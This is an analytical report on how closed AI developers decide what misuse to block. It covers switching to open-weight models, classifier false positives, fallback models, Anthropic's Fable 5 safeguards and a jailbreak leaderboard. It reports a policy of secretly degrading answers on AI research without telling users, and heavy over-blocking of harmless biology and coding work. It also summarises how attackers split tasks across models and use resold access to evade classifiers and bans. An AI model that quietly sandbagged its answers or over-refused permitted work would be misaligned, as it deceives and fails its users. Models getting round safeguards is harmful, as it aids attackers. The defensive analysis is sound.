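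If this is possible, a restriction can be useful even when an open-weight model is equally good and everyone switches to it. In the third row of the table, both models give a 10% chance of success and the restriction prevents nothing. But if someone with unrestricted use of both models would succeed 15% of the time, blocking the closed model lowers the success rate to 10%, which prevents 45 break-ins a year.

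But combining models also makes restrictions harder to enforce. If the closed model receives only the innocent-looking part of a task, its classifier is unlikely to flag it. The restriction then blocks fewer people than its developer thinks, so the real value of b is lower.

Attackers do mix models. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (October 2026) described a group that used ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model against several high-value targets. That doesn't show that the combination worked better than one model would have. The group might have used a second model because it was cheaper for some tasks, or as a backup.

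### Averages hide who the restriction stops

The chances of success in the formula depend heavily on who the attacker is. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) argues that developers often leave their assumptions about attackers vague or unstated, which makes their risk estimates hard to interpret or compare. It proposes that, before testing a model, developers specify the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organization, infrastructure, money and time.

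Leaving this out can also make the estimate wrong. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the 1,000 people in the starting case are really two groups:

| | Novices | Skilled attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 900 | 100 |
| Succeed with the closed model (c) | 5% | 55% |
| Succeed with an open-weight model (o) | 2% | 50% |
| Succeed with neither (z) | 0% | 10% |
| Switch when blocked (s) | 40% | 100% |
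| Break-ins prevented | 34 | 4.5 |

Without the restriction, the skilled attackers would commit more than half of the break-ins. But novices would have committed nearly 90% of the break-ins that the restriction prevents, because the skilled attackers all switch to an alternative and do almost as well with it.

Using averages in the formula would overstate the benefit, because the people most likely to switch also get the most out of an open-weight model. Across all 1,000 people, the average values are 10% for c, 6.8% for o, 1% for z and 46% for s, which would give 57 break-ins prevented instead of the true figure of 38.5. A developer should therefore do the calculation separately for each kind of attacker and add up the results.

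### How much models help

The most direct way to measure c − z is a human uplift trial. Researchers randomly assign novices to work with an AI model or with only ordinary tools such as a search engine, then compare how often each group succeeds at a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task. To measure c − z, researchers should switch off the model's safeguards, because c describes people who get the help they ask for.

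Zhang lists uplift trials, automated tests and red-teaming (in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model) as the three main ways to evaluate misuse. Automated tests and red-teaming are better at showing what a model knows than whether a novice could use that knowledge.

Uplift trials need many people when success is rare. Researchers would need roughly 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 10% and 1%. A developer deciding whether to loosen a restriction also needs to compare the closed model with an open-weight one. If their success rates were 10% and 6%, detecting the difference would take about 720 people in each group, and for laboratory work each person might need weeks of supervised time.

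A small trial can't rule out a serious risk. If 50 novices try a task with a model's help and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 6%, at the 95% confidence level. That rate would be alarming if the task were building a biological weapon. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger telling a Canadian parliamentary committee that existing tests can show an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe."

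Developers have mostly restricted help with biological weapons because they couldn't rule out uplift, rather than because they had measured a large one. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models after tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. In February 2026, according to Zhang, Anthropic said it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state weapons programs. Because D is so high, restricting first and measuring later is reasonable. But failing to rule out uplift is weak evidence that c − z is large, and a developer shouldn't assign it a large value in the formula on that basis.

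Some evidence shows how c compares with o in biology, though it is old. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested it on practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Zhang reports that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and that open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. The best models came within five points of the estimated score of human experts. If people's real chances of success with open and closed models were equally close, the value of a biology restriction at that time came almost entirely from stopping people who wouldn't switch to an open-weight model. But a model's score on troubleshooting questions doesn't measure a novice's chance of success in a laboratory, and closed models have improved a great deal since.

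For hacking, real attacks provide another kind of evidence, and officials interpret it differently. In a November 2026 alert, reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), the FBI said that ARTEX lets people with little technical expertise carry out complex operations against many targets at once. Some intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. By contrast, Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as finding that same month that none of the weaknesses attackers were exploiting were new, and that the tools gave them nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get.

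These assessments are compatible because they use different baselines. The NCSC compared the tools with what a typical attacker already has, so z is fairly high and c − z is modest. The FBI described people with little skill, whose z is close to zero.

Anthropic's experience supports the FBI's view. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says Anthropic found evidence that attackers it would once have called unsophisticated were working at the technical level of far more capable ones. Jason Baker, the consultant who described the Russian-language forums to Axios, was more skeptical in June. He said much of the AI-written attack code that researchers had found in real use wasn't very good, and that most criminals still lacked the skill to greatly expand their operations with AI.

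None of this evidence gives a value for c − z. Investigators mostly see attacks that did damage or that someone noticed. They don't know how many novices attempted an attack with an AI model and failed, or what the successful ones would have managed without it.

AI can also increase harm without changing anyone's chance of success. According to Martin, the NCSC said that AI tools make attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. If attempts are faster and cheaper, people will make more of them, so N rises even if c stays the same. A restriction that pushes attackers onto slower or more expensive tools can therefore prevent some attempts, but the formula leaves out this benefit because it holds N fixed.

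### Which models attackers use

A developer can't track where the people it blocks go afterward, so the next best evidence for estimating s is which models attackers are known to have used.

One of the best-documented cases is a series of break-ins at South Korean banks between late September and early October 2026. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) reported that the security firm CrowdStrike had traced them to a hacker who used ARTEX with several AI models. The FBI estimated that the data of about 67,000 people leaked. CrowdStrike could identify the models because the attacker had left folders of records open on the internet.

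The attacker mainly used DeepSeek v4.1-flash, probably through a reseller, according to the CrowdStrike findings quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026). The attacker also ran sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but at least some of those used GLM-5.3 and the American model Grok 4.6 instead of Claude. Anthropic's classifiers could not have blocked requests to those models. It isn't clear whether Claude powered any of the other sessions.

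This case suggests that skilled attackers treat models as interchangeable. It also suggests that people who leave closed assistants may still be visible to a provider. This attacker seems to have rented access to DeepSeek rather than running it on a private machine, so the company processing the requests could in principle have noticed them.

The NCSC saw a similar mix of sources in its wider review, attributing the fall in attackers' costs largely to widely available hacking tools "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers." These resellers sell unauthorized access to a model's API, the connection through which other software sends it requests.

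Open-weight models and resold access affect different terms in the formula. A blocked attacker who turns to an open-weight model counts toward s. One who buys resold access to a closed model has got around that model's account checks, so b is lower than it looked. The NCSC didn't say how common each was, so its finding is hard to quantify.

The FBI's later *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (December 5, 2026), which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, warned that largely automated attacks had hit critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October. It linked recent attacks to ARTEX and similar tools. ARTEX works with both open-weight and closed models, so finding its traces on a victim's network doesn't show which kind the attacker used.

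AI companies' threat reports are even less useful for estimating s. Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic sees misuse only of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may deliberately use open-weight models or other providers to avoid its monitoring. Anthropic's data would therefore look the same whether 10% or 90% of blocked people switched.

Cases from security firms have a different bias. CrowdStrike learned which models the bank attacker used because the attacker was careless, and more careful attackers may choose different models.

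The evidence suggests that s, the share of blocked people who switch to the open-weight model, is high for skilled hackers in late 2026. For novices, and for misuse other than hacking, any value of s is close to a guess, so it makes sense to try several and see whether the decision changes. In the starting case of the worked example, where the open-weight model gives a 6% chance of success and the closed model gives 10%, the restriction prevents 72 break-ins if 20% of blocked people switch and 40.5 if 90% do. Once the open-weight model has caught up, it prevents 64.8 and 8.1. Uncertainty about switching therefore matters much more when the models are equal, which is also when a developer is most likely to consider loosening the restriction.

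The value of o needs the same care, because it can differ greatly between tasks. Lawfare noted that evaluators found Moonshot AI's earlier Kimi 2.5 competitive with leading closed models on structured security tasks but weaker at finding and exploiting flaws. Most of the attacks the NCSC described exploited familiar weaknesses, such as forgotten keys and unprotected connections. An open-weight model may already be good enough for attacks like these, so restricting a closed model's help with them would prevent little harm. Restricting its help with finding new flaws could prevent a lot more.

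### What monitoring and bans add

Monitoring and bans can stop people the filters missed. This lowers c in the formula, because fewer of those people succeed.

Monitoring works best against long tasks. Suppose each harmful request has a 5% chance of leading to a ban. Someone who needs 30 requests to break into a network has only a 21% chance of finishing (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21), while someone who needs three has an 86% chance. Real detection is less reliable than this, because a disguise that gets past the monitors once will probably get past them again. Still, even a weak monitor can be a serious obstacle to an attack that takes hundreds of steps. It does little about a single dangerous answer, because a user who is banned afterward still has the information.

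A usage policy gives a developer grounds for these bans, but it achieves very little if the developer can't monitor use and close accounts. After news of the bank attacks, ARTEX's developers added a rule against break-ins and data theft to its terms of use. According to 정, The Wall Street Journal thought the rule would be hard to enforce because the program was public. The original developer then took down the main download page in October, according to the FBI alert, but other people had already made copies and modified versions. In early November, researchers could see more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet.

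Developers of closed models are better placed to detect misuse, and Axios reported that OpenAI would probably detect and ban an attacker using ChatGPT. But it's hard to say how well companies enforce their policies, because they know how many accounts they close but not how many misusers they miss. A company that bans 1,000 accounts might have caught nearly all of the misuse on its service or 1% of it. A rise in bans could equally mean better detection or more misuse. A company could test its enforcement by having people open ordinary accounts and break the rules in realistic ways, then counting how many get caught and how long it takes.

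Resellers also weaken bans. If many customers share a reseller's account, closing it may cut them all off for a while, but the reseller can open another, and the developer may never learn who sent the harmful requests. Checking the account holder's identity also helps less when someone else is sending the requests.

### Whether strict limits drive misusers out of sight

If monitoring works, refusing too much could backfire. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) argues against strict limits on hacking help. His reasoning is that attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, where dedicated teams can watch and block them, and that they already have open-weight models only a few months behind. He says companies should therefore offer their closed models' best security capabilities widely, with monitoring, abuse detection and rapid response,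 and that this would help defenders more than attackers because defenders are far more numerous and control the software under attack.

The formula can be used to find when a restriction does harm by driving people to an open-weight model. If both models again give a 10% chance of success, but monitoring stops 40% of the people who would have succeeded with the closed model, the chance of success with the closed model falls to 6%. Someone using an open-weight model without supervision still has a 10% chance. If half of the blocked people switch, the restriction prevents 4.5 break-ins a year. If more than 56% switch, it causes more break-ins than it prevents, and at 80% it adds about 20 a year.

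The same argument fails for the stronger closed model in the table. Monitoring would cut an attacker's chance of success with that model from 30% to 18%, still well above the open-weight model's 10%. Even if every blocked person switched, the restriction would prevent 72 break-ins a year. So the worry about driving attackers to open-weight models is strongest for help that those models already give equally well, and it's a poor reason to remove limits on what only the newest closed models can do.

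The objection also depends on attackers staying on the monitored service if the developer lets them. Saxe's own view that attackers mostly avoid closed models makes this doubtful. If they do, loosening restrictions won't bring many of them under observation, and the case for loosening rests on how much it helps defenders. But Anthropic's reports show that some attackers use closed models despite the risk of getting caught, and less experienced ones may not realize that anyone is watching.

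Saxe wrote in July 2026 that AI had brought no crisis and that threat reports from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft mostly showed it improving existing tactics. The NCSC has since reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, starting in September. The rise makes his view of the scale of the problem less reassuring, but the NCSC also found that good security practice would prevent nearly all of the attacks, which supports his emphasis on defense.

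His argument is about hacking, and it applies much less well to biological weapons. Defenders can use a model's hacking skills to repair software within days, but there is no equally quick fix for people's vulnerability to a new pathogen. Monitoring is also weaker protection when a few answers might be enough for an attacker, and one missed case could lead to thousands of deaths.

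## Choosing what a closed model should block

The developer of a closed model has to decide which subjects to restrict, where to draw the line within each one, what a user gets when a request crosses the line, and when to move that line. Claude Fable 5 is a useful example because Anthropic has published many of its rules for the model and has revised them several times since launching it in June 2026.

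### Which subjects to restrict

Anthropic restricted hacking and biology because misuse could do great damage and the model could give much more help than other tools. In hacking, it found that Fable 5's underlying model was very good at finding security flaws in software and at carrying out the other stages of an attack. In biology, Anthropic pointed to a test on the simple viruses that doctors use to deliver gene therapies. Without any training for the task, the model beat specialized protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

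Fable 5's classifiers also cover distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. Anthropic says it worries that distillation could spread near-frontier abilities to models released without safeguards. If so, restricting it could lengthen the lag between closed and open-weight models. The restriction also protects Anthropic from competitors, so outsiders have more reason to ask for evidence of the harm it prevents.

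A request isn't in scope for Anthropic's hacking classifiers just because it's illegal or annoying. They leave out ordinary fraud, cheating in video games, web scraping and theft from cryptocurrency wallets. The company covers some of these with other classifiers and doesn't consider others harmful.

### Four categories of hacking request

If Fable 5 refused everything to do with hacking, defenders couldn't use it to check their own code. Anthropic therefore trained the classifiers to distinguish four categories. An exploit (second row) is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability.

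| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from antivirus software, smuggling out stolen data | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a system to test it, writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
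| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known vulnerabilities, studying how a piece of malware works | Allow |

Anthropic prohibits help with techniques that are much more useful to attackers than to defenders, though some have uses for both. Security teams, for example, practice hiding from antivirus software to test whether their alarms work. Anthropic still prohibits help with this because it is common in real attacks and can do a lot of damage.

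If a thief and a security tester both request code that breaks into a login server, their requests fall into the high-risk category. Fable 5 should block both because a classifier can't distinguish between them. If the tester asks for help fixing a known vulnerability in the server, the request is benign.

### A rule tied to what other models can do

The table treats finding vulnerabilities differently depending on what other companies' models can do. Anthropic reasons that if many models can find a vulnerability, blocking Fable 5 from finding it barely slows attackers but stops defenders from fixing it. If only Fable 5 can find it, a leak of that ability could be dangerous.

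The rule loosens when open-weight models catch up and tightens when the closed model pulls ahead, without Anthropic having to rewrite it. Suppose Fable 5 can find 100 vulnerabilities in a company's software and the best widely available model can find 60 of them. The rule restricts the other 40. If a new open-weight model can find 85, the rule restricts only 15. If Anthropic's next model can then find 150, it restricts 65.

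Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks takes into account what other tools can already do. Its example is Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell that month would be rated serious, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

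The written rule adjusts by itself, but someone has to test each strong new open-weight model and retrain the classifier when the results change. A harder problem is that a request to "check this code for security flaws" doesn't indicate how difficult the flaws are to find, and nobody knows in advance which of them other models would miss. Passing the request to a weaker model partly solves this, since the user receives only the flaws that the weaker model can find.

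A capability should count as "widely available" only if the public can use it. A rival's closed model may be able to find a vulnerability while its safeguards stop the public from using that ability. A developer should therefore test rival closed models with their safeguards on, as an ordinary customer gets them, and open-weight models with their refusals removed.

The rule was tested within days of the launch, when Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the demonstration. Attackers could therefore easily get this help from other models.

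Anthropic tightened the safeguards anyway. It trained a new classifier that blocks the researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases, and accepted that the classifier would flag more harmless coding and debugging requests. At the time, it was working closely with the US government, whose export controls had led it to take Fable 5 offline. The episode shows that a developer under pressure may tighten a restriction even when its own tests suggest the restriction prevents little harm.

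The availability rule also covers only finding vulnerabilities, not writing exploits. Anthropic blocks Fable 5 from writing exploits whether or not other models can write them, because attackers can build exploits from public reports and security patches. GLM-5.3 has since built exploits from Firefox's patches, so blocking simple ones like these probably prevents less harm than it did in June. It would make sense to extend the rule to exploits, but with stronger proof that other models can already write them, because a working exploit is ready to do damage, while finding a vulnerability also lets a defender fix it.

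### The safety margin and the arithmetic of false positives

No classifier can sort requests perfectly, so a developer has to choose between blocking more harmless requests and allowing more harmful ones. Anthropic sets its classifiers to allow only requests that look clearly safe, so they also block some that are probably harmless. It calls these probably harmless requests the safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

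The margin also helps against weak jailbreaks. Someone who gets slightly past the classifier can get answers only to requests just beyond the line, which are probably harmless, and would need a better jailbreak for the dangerous ones.

Blocking harmful requests also produces many false positives, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 of every million requests are harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It blocks 95 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones. More than 99% of the requests it blocks are harmless, so it would be unfair to ban a user over a single flag.

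Moving the line changes both numbers. The rates in this table are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Where the line is | Share of harmful requests caught | Share of harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80% | 0.1% | 80 | 1,000 |
| Middle | 95% | 1% | 95 | 9,999 |
| Strict | 99% | 5% | 99 | 49,995 |

Going from the lenient line to the middle one blocks 15 more harmful requests and about 9,000 more harmless ones, or about 600 harmless requests for each harmful one. Going from the middle line to the strict one blocks only four more harmful requests, along with about 10,000 harmless requests for each of them.

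Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm each block prevents. If a wrongly blocked request costs its user $1 in lost time, moving to the middle line costs $600 per extra harmful request blocked, and moving to the strict line costs about $10,000. In the starting case of the earlier break-in example, blocking one person lowered the chance of a $100,000 break-in from 10% to 3.5%, which prevents $6,500 of damage on average. If each blocked person sends one request, only the move to the middle line is worth its cost.

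The best line moves when open-weight models catch up. If an open-weight model gives equally good help and 95% of blocked people switch to it, each block prevents only $450 of damage, and the lenient line becomes the best of the three. A developer in this position can shrink the safety margin before deciding whether to abolish the restriction.

The answer is very different for biological weapons. In the earlier example, each block lowered the chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people by half a percentage point, which saves 50 lives on average. Even if only one request in a million were harmful, moving from middle to strict would cost about $1 million for each extra harmful request blocked. Most people would consider that well worth paying to save 50 lives, but the estimate depends on a guess about how much each block lowers the chance of an attack.

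A better classifier can reduce both kinds of mistake at once, which moving the line can't do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the successor released in September, describes a two-stage classifier. A probe, a small detector that reads the main model's internal activity, screens all traffic and escalates anything that looks related to hacking. A separate language model then examines the escalated conversations, and the system uses the outputs of both to decide whether to block.

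To see why two stages help, suppose the probe catches 99% of harmful requests and flags 5% of harmless ones. The second model then catches 96% of the harmful requests it sees and clears 90% of the harmless ones. Together they block about 95 harmful requests and 5,000 harmless ones, half as many false positives as the middle row of the table. The second model, which is slower and more expensive, reads only about 5% of the traffic.

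A developer can tolerate more false alarms when monitoring conversations after the model answers than when blocking them, because harmless users who are flagged have already received their answers. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation right after responding. On Fable 5, with a false-positive rate of 1%, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't count misuse that both missed. A 1% false-positive rate would still mean flagging roughly 10,000 of every million harmless conversations. The method has also uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed.

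### What a flagged request gets

When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic passed flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model. The fallback now depends on the subject. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, hacking requests still go to Opus 4.8, while requests about biology, chemistry and cutting-edge AI development go to the newer Opus 5. Attempts to extract the model's private reasoning have no fallback.

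After a fallback in Anthropic's own apps, the user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered. The conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. It may then fall back again, because the classifiers check the whole conversation, including the original request. They also check files, search results and anything else the model reads, so text the user didn't write can trigger a fallback.

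A fallback lowers the cost of a false positive. A refusal might cost a user $1 of lost time, while a slightly worse answer from Opus might cost 20 cents. In the example above, moving from middle to strict would then cost $2,000 per extra harmful request blocked, instead of $10,000. Each block prevents $6,500 of damage, so the move would be worthwhile. A developer that uses fallbacks can therefore justify a larger safety margin.

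Wrongdoers also get help from the weaker fallback model. In the break-in example, people who gave up on AI after a block succeeded 1% of the time. If a fallback raised their success rate to 4%, the restriction would prevent 45 break-ins a year instead of 58.5. A fallback that is no better at the dangerous task than the best open-weight model gives a determined attacker nothing new, but it still helps a novice who would never have downloaded an open-weight model.

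Opus 4.8 didn't clearly meet that standard when Anthropic chose it. With filters off, it did much better than the open-weight GLM-5.2 on CAISI's test of building attacks on Chrome. The fallback model therefore needs its own safeguards. Opus 4.8 has them, but they may be the weaker part of the system. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model.

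Fallbacks also make the product worse at unrelated work. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser restrictions. paddo reports that Anthropic attributed the gap to the hacking safeguards, though the tasks had nothing to do with hacking.

This burden falls unevenly across users. Anthropic said at launch that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but a virologist might have hit one in almost every session.

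Anthropic charges customers for requests that its biology, distillation or AI-development classifiers block before the model has written anything, which makes it more expensive to probe the safeguards for gaps. It limits these charges to the subjects where its false-positive rates are lowest. Hacking requests blocked at the same point are free, presumably because too many of them are harmless.

### The restriction that users couldn't see

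At first, Anthropic had Fable 5 itself answer requests about building advanced AI, but deliberately made those answers worse without telling users. The restriction applied to work such as designing the systems that train large models. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes Anthropic's documentation as listing methods such as "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". The first changes the instructions the model receives, the second alters its internal activity as it runs, and the third adjusts a small number of its parameters.

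Developers and researchers were furious. The policy analyst Dean W. Ball called it "shockingly hostile" to degrade the model's performance on machine learning research without telling the user. Anthropic quickly changed the policy and now tells users when it refuses such a request or passes it to a weaker model.

Hiding a restriction can slow attackers, but when harmful requests are as rare as in the example above, most of the people it misleads are innocent. An attacker who sees a notice knows which wording failed and can try another, while one who gets a subtly bad answer may waste days on it. Innocent users may waste the same time, and they can't report a false positive they don't know about, so the developer loses reports it needs to improve the classifier. Once users know that a model sometimes does worse on purpose, they also have reason to doubt any bad answer it gives.

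*Behold Mythos!* criticizes even the visible version, comparing it to Microsoft forbidding people to use Windows to build competing software. The objection has some merit, because a developer that blocks AI research protects its own lead whether or not it also prevents harm. Anthropic now says it restricts only a narrow set of tasks, such as designing specialized AI chips and the infrastructure for training a model across many machines.

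### Partial answers and adjustable filters

OpenAI and Google have divided requests differently. OpenAI introduced a training method called safe completions when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Earlier training had taught models to either comply with a request or refuse it. The new method rewards the model for being as helpful as it can while keeping its answer safe, and penalizes more dangerous answers more heavily.

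A model trained this way might explain to the security tester how attacks on login servers usually work and how to check whether the server has the latest fixes, but leave out the working code. Everyone gets the same partial answer, so the model doesn't need to guess who is asking. This suits requests where an overview is harmless and only the details are dangerous. It works less well when the user needs the working code, as the tester does.

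Partial answers have two weaknesses that a fallback doesn't. The model that can produce the dangerous details also has to identify which ones to leave out, and an attacker can ask for the missing pieces one at a time. For biology, OpenAI supplemented partial answers in GPT-5 with a fast classifier to pick out biology-related conversations and a slower reasoning model to check whether the content was dangerous, a design similar to Anthropic's two stages.

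As of 2025, Google let businesses building on its Gemini models choose how readily filters blocked harassment, hate speech, sexual content and dangerous content, while protections against the worst material, such as child abuse, stayed on. A children's education app and a crime-fiction editor could use different settings. The adjustable filters blocked content based on how likely it was to be harmful, not how severe the harm would be. That approach is reasonable for insults but not for biological weapons, where a request with a 2% chance of being malicious may deserve more caution than a rude message with a 90% chance.

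Both companies have released several generations of models since then and may have changed these designs, but developers of any closed model still face the same choices. A partial answer is best when a few details separate a safe answer from a dangerous one. Falling back to a weaker model is better when the danger comes from the strongest model's skill. Adjustable filters are best for content that offends some audiences but not others.

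### Redrawing the line in biology

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, including ordinary health questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that building a more precise classifier first would have delayed access by weeks or months for everyone, including people who never ask about biology.

It is hard to block only dangerous research because useful research can closely resemble it. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. To develop the blood-pressure drug captopril, they isolated parts of a snake venom that make people's blood pressure crash. Anthropic says sophisticated wrongdoers disguise dangerous work as ordinary research.

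After the launch, Anthropic rewrote its rules for what its biology classifier should block, describing harmless uses in much more detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training examples from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier. In tests of the version released in August, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%.

Most of the benefit went to people asking about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork, and to doctors and nurses. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed restricted, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

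Anthropic loosened the restriction in this update because it had found a better way to tell harmless requests from dangerous ones, not because open-weight models had caught up. It still said that Fable 5 could give malicious users abilities they couldn't find anywhere else. Loosening a restriction for this reason is the easiest kind to defend, provided the classifier still catches the harmful requests. Anthropic checked that it generally did, but the 85% figure describes only the fallbacks that disappeared, not how many dangerous requests now get through.

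### Redrawing the line in hacking

With Fable 5.1, Anthropic began letting all users search for vulnerabilities in source code, the form of a program that people write and read. It still blocks searches in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form that companies usually ship. Defenders normally have the source code of their own programs, while attackers often have only the binary.

This seems to have replaced the availability rule for source code. What a user is looking for no longer has to be something other models could find. Anthropic gave the balance between attackers and defenders as its reason and didn't mention open-weight models.

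Its test results support drawing the line between finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them. In a test on open-source software, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 found flaws at nearly the same rate, in 78.7% and 79.4% of attempts. But Mythos 5.1 turned a flaw into full control of the program's execution on 17 targets, compared with four for Opus 5. In a separate test, Mythos 5.1 wrote working exploits for an old version of Firefox in 98% of attempts, compared with 52.4% for Opus 5.

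Anthropic already let people use Opus 5 to search source code for flaws, so letting them do the same with Fable 5.1 probably added little risk. Letting them write exploits with it would have added much more. But the test counted only whether a model found some flaw, so Mythos 5.1 might still find difficult flaws that Opus 5 misses.

Anthropic also widened the safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking, yet it expected fewer false positives than with Fable 5. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports a 60% reduction, which combines the effects of a better classifier and Anthropic's decision to stop restricting one common kind of request. The figure therefore overstates how much more accurate the classifier became. A developer could separate the two effects by running the old and new classifiers on the same requests and judging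 both by the new rules.

Anthropic's help page lists the same restricted areas for Fable 5.2 as for Fable 5 and 5.1, and warns people who work in hacking or biology to expect frequent fallbacks.

### When no line is good enough

In August, Axios reported that Anthropic believed it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. By the end of November, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because of weaknesses in its misuse classifiers. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company wanted its safety and security measures to keep up with development.

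The release pause is separate from Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay was mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. The release pause limits who can use a finished model, so it works like a guardrail that blocks every request from the general public.

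Anthropic had faced a similar choice in June. Its biology classifier was too crude, so it released Fable 5 with almost all of biology blocked. This wide safety margin was enough because dangerous requests were mostly confined to recognizable subjects. A wide margin is a poor solution if a skilled user can jailbreak the classifier, or if the dangerous skill is useful in so much ordinary work that blocking it would ruin the product. For example, a model may need the same programming skills to repair a program as to attack it.

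Holding a model back also has a downside that grows over time. Defenders outside the company's access programs can't use the model to find vulnerabilities in their own systems, while open-weight models keep improving. If Kimi K3.1 Pro's successors reach the level of Fable 5.2 during the pause, some of Fable 5.2's restrictions will prevent less harm than they do now. The developer would then have reason to loosen Fable 5.2's guardrails while still holding back the next model.

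## Testing whether safeguards stop misuse and spare legitimate users

A guardrail can fail by letting misuse through or by blocking people who mean no harm, and each failure needs its own test. A model could get a perfect score on the misuse test by refusing every request, or on the false-positive test by answering every request, so developers need both results to judge whether it is fit to release.

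Developers run both kinds of test on their own models, but they usually compare a new model with its predecessor. That comparison can show that safeguards have improved without showing whether they work well, so outside tests that evaluate several companies' models in the same way are especially useful.

### The cost of getting past a closed model's safeguards

In July 2026, FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, ran the same attacks against four leading closed models (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The researchers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and combined them automatically. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that experts had put together. The harmful requests covered cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

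A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of these five areas. This excludes lucky one-off successes. The team then estimated the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search with its tools.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
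|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may still be breakable despite the zeros. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, up to about 0.3% of all possible combinations could still work, at the 95% confidence level, so the last two costs are minimums.

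A model's safeguards can also be much weaker in one area than another. Ten of the expert combinations were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on its successor, Grok 4.5. But Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 in each of the other four areas, and finding one for hacking requests cost only $24. A developer that reports only an improvement in biology could therefore mislead readers about the model's safeguards as a whole.

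The dollar figures are useful for comparing models, but they aren't reliable estimates of what an attack would cost. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), explains that they are based on a low-effort attacker, and that an expert could probably find far more ways around the safeguards. The researchers also left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses. But a real attacker could lose their account while trying combinations, which would make the search harder than the dollar figures suggest.

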